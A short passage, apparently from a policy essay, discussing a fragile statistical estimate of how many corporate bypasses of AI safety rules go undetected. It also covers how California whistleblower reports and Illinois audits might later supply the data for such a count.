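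The estimate is fragile, since 3 cases in common instead of 2 would lower the total from 24 to 16. It also tends to be too low, because it assumes that auditors are no more likely to find a bypass known from a tip than any other. A careless bypass that leaves messages and invoices is easier for everybody to find than one that two executives agree on over lunch, so both searches tend to find the same careless cases and the overlap is too large.

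The data for such a count may exist in a few years. From January 2027, California's attorney general must produce a yearly report on the whistleblower reports received from covered employees, and the first Illinois audits are due after that. But the California report will contain only anonymized, aggregated data, and Illinois developers can redact their auditors' findings. Someone with access to both sets of full records would have to match the tips and findings that concern the same event, and neither state's law gives anyone that job.
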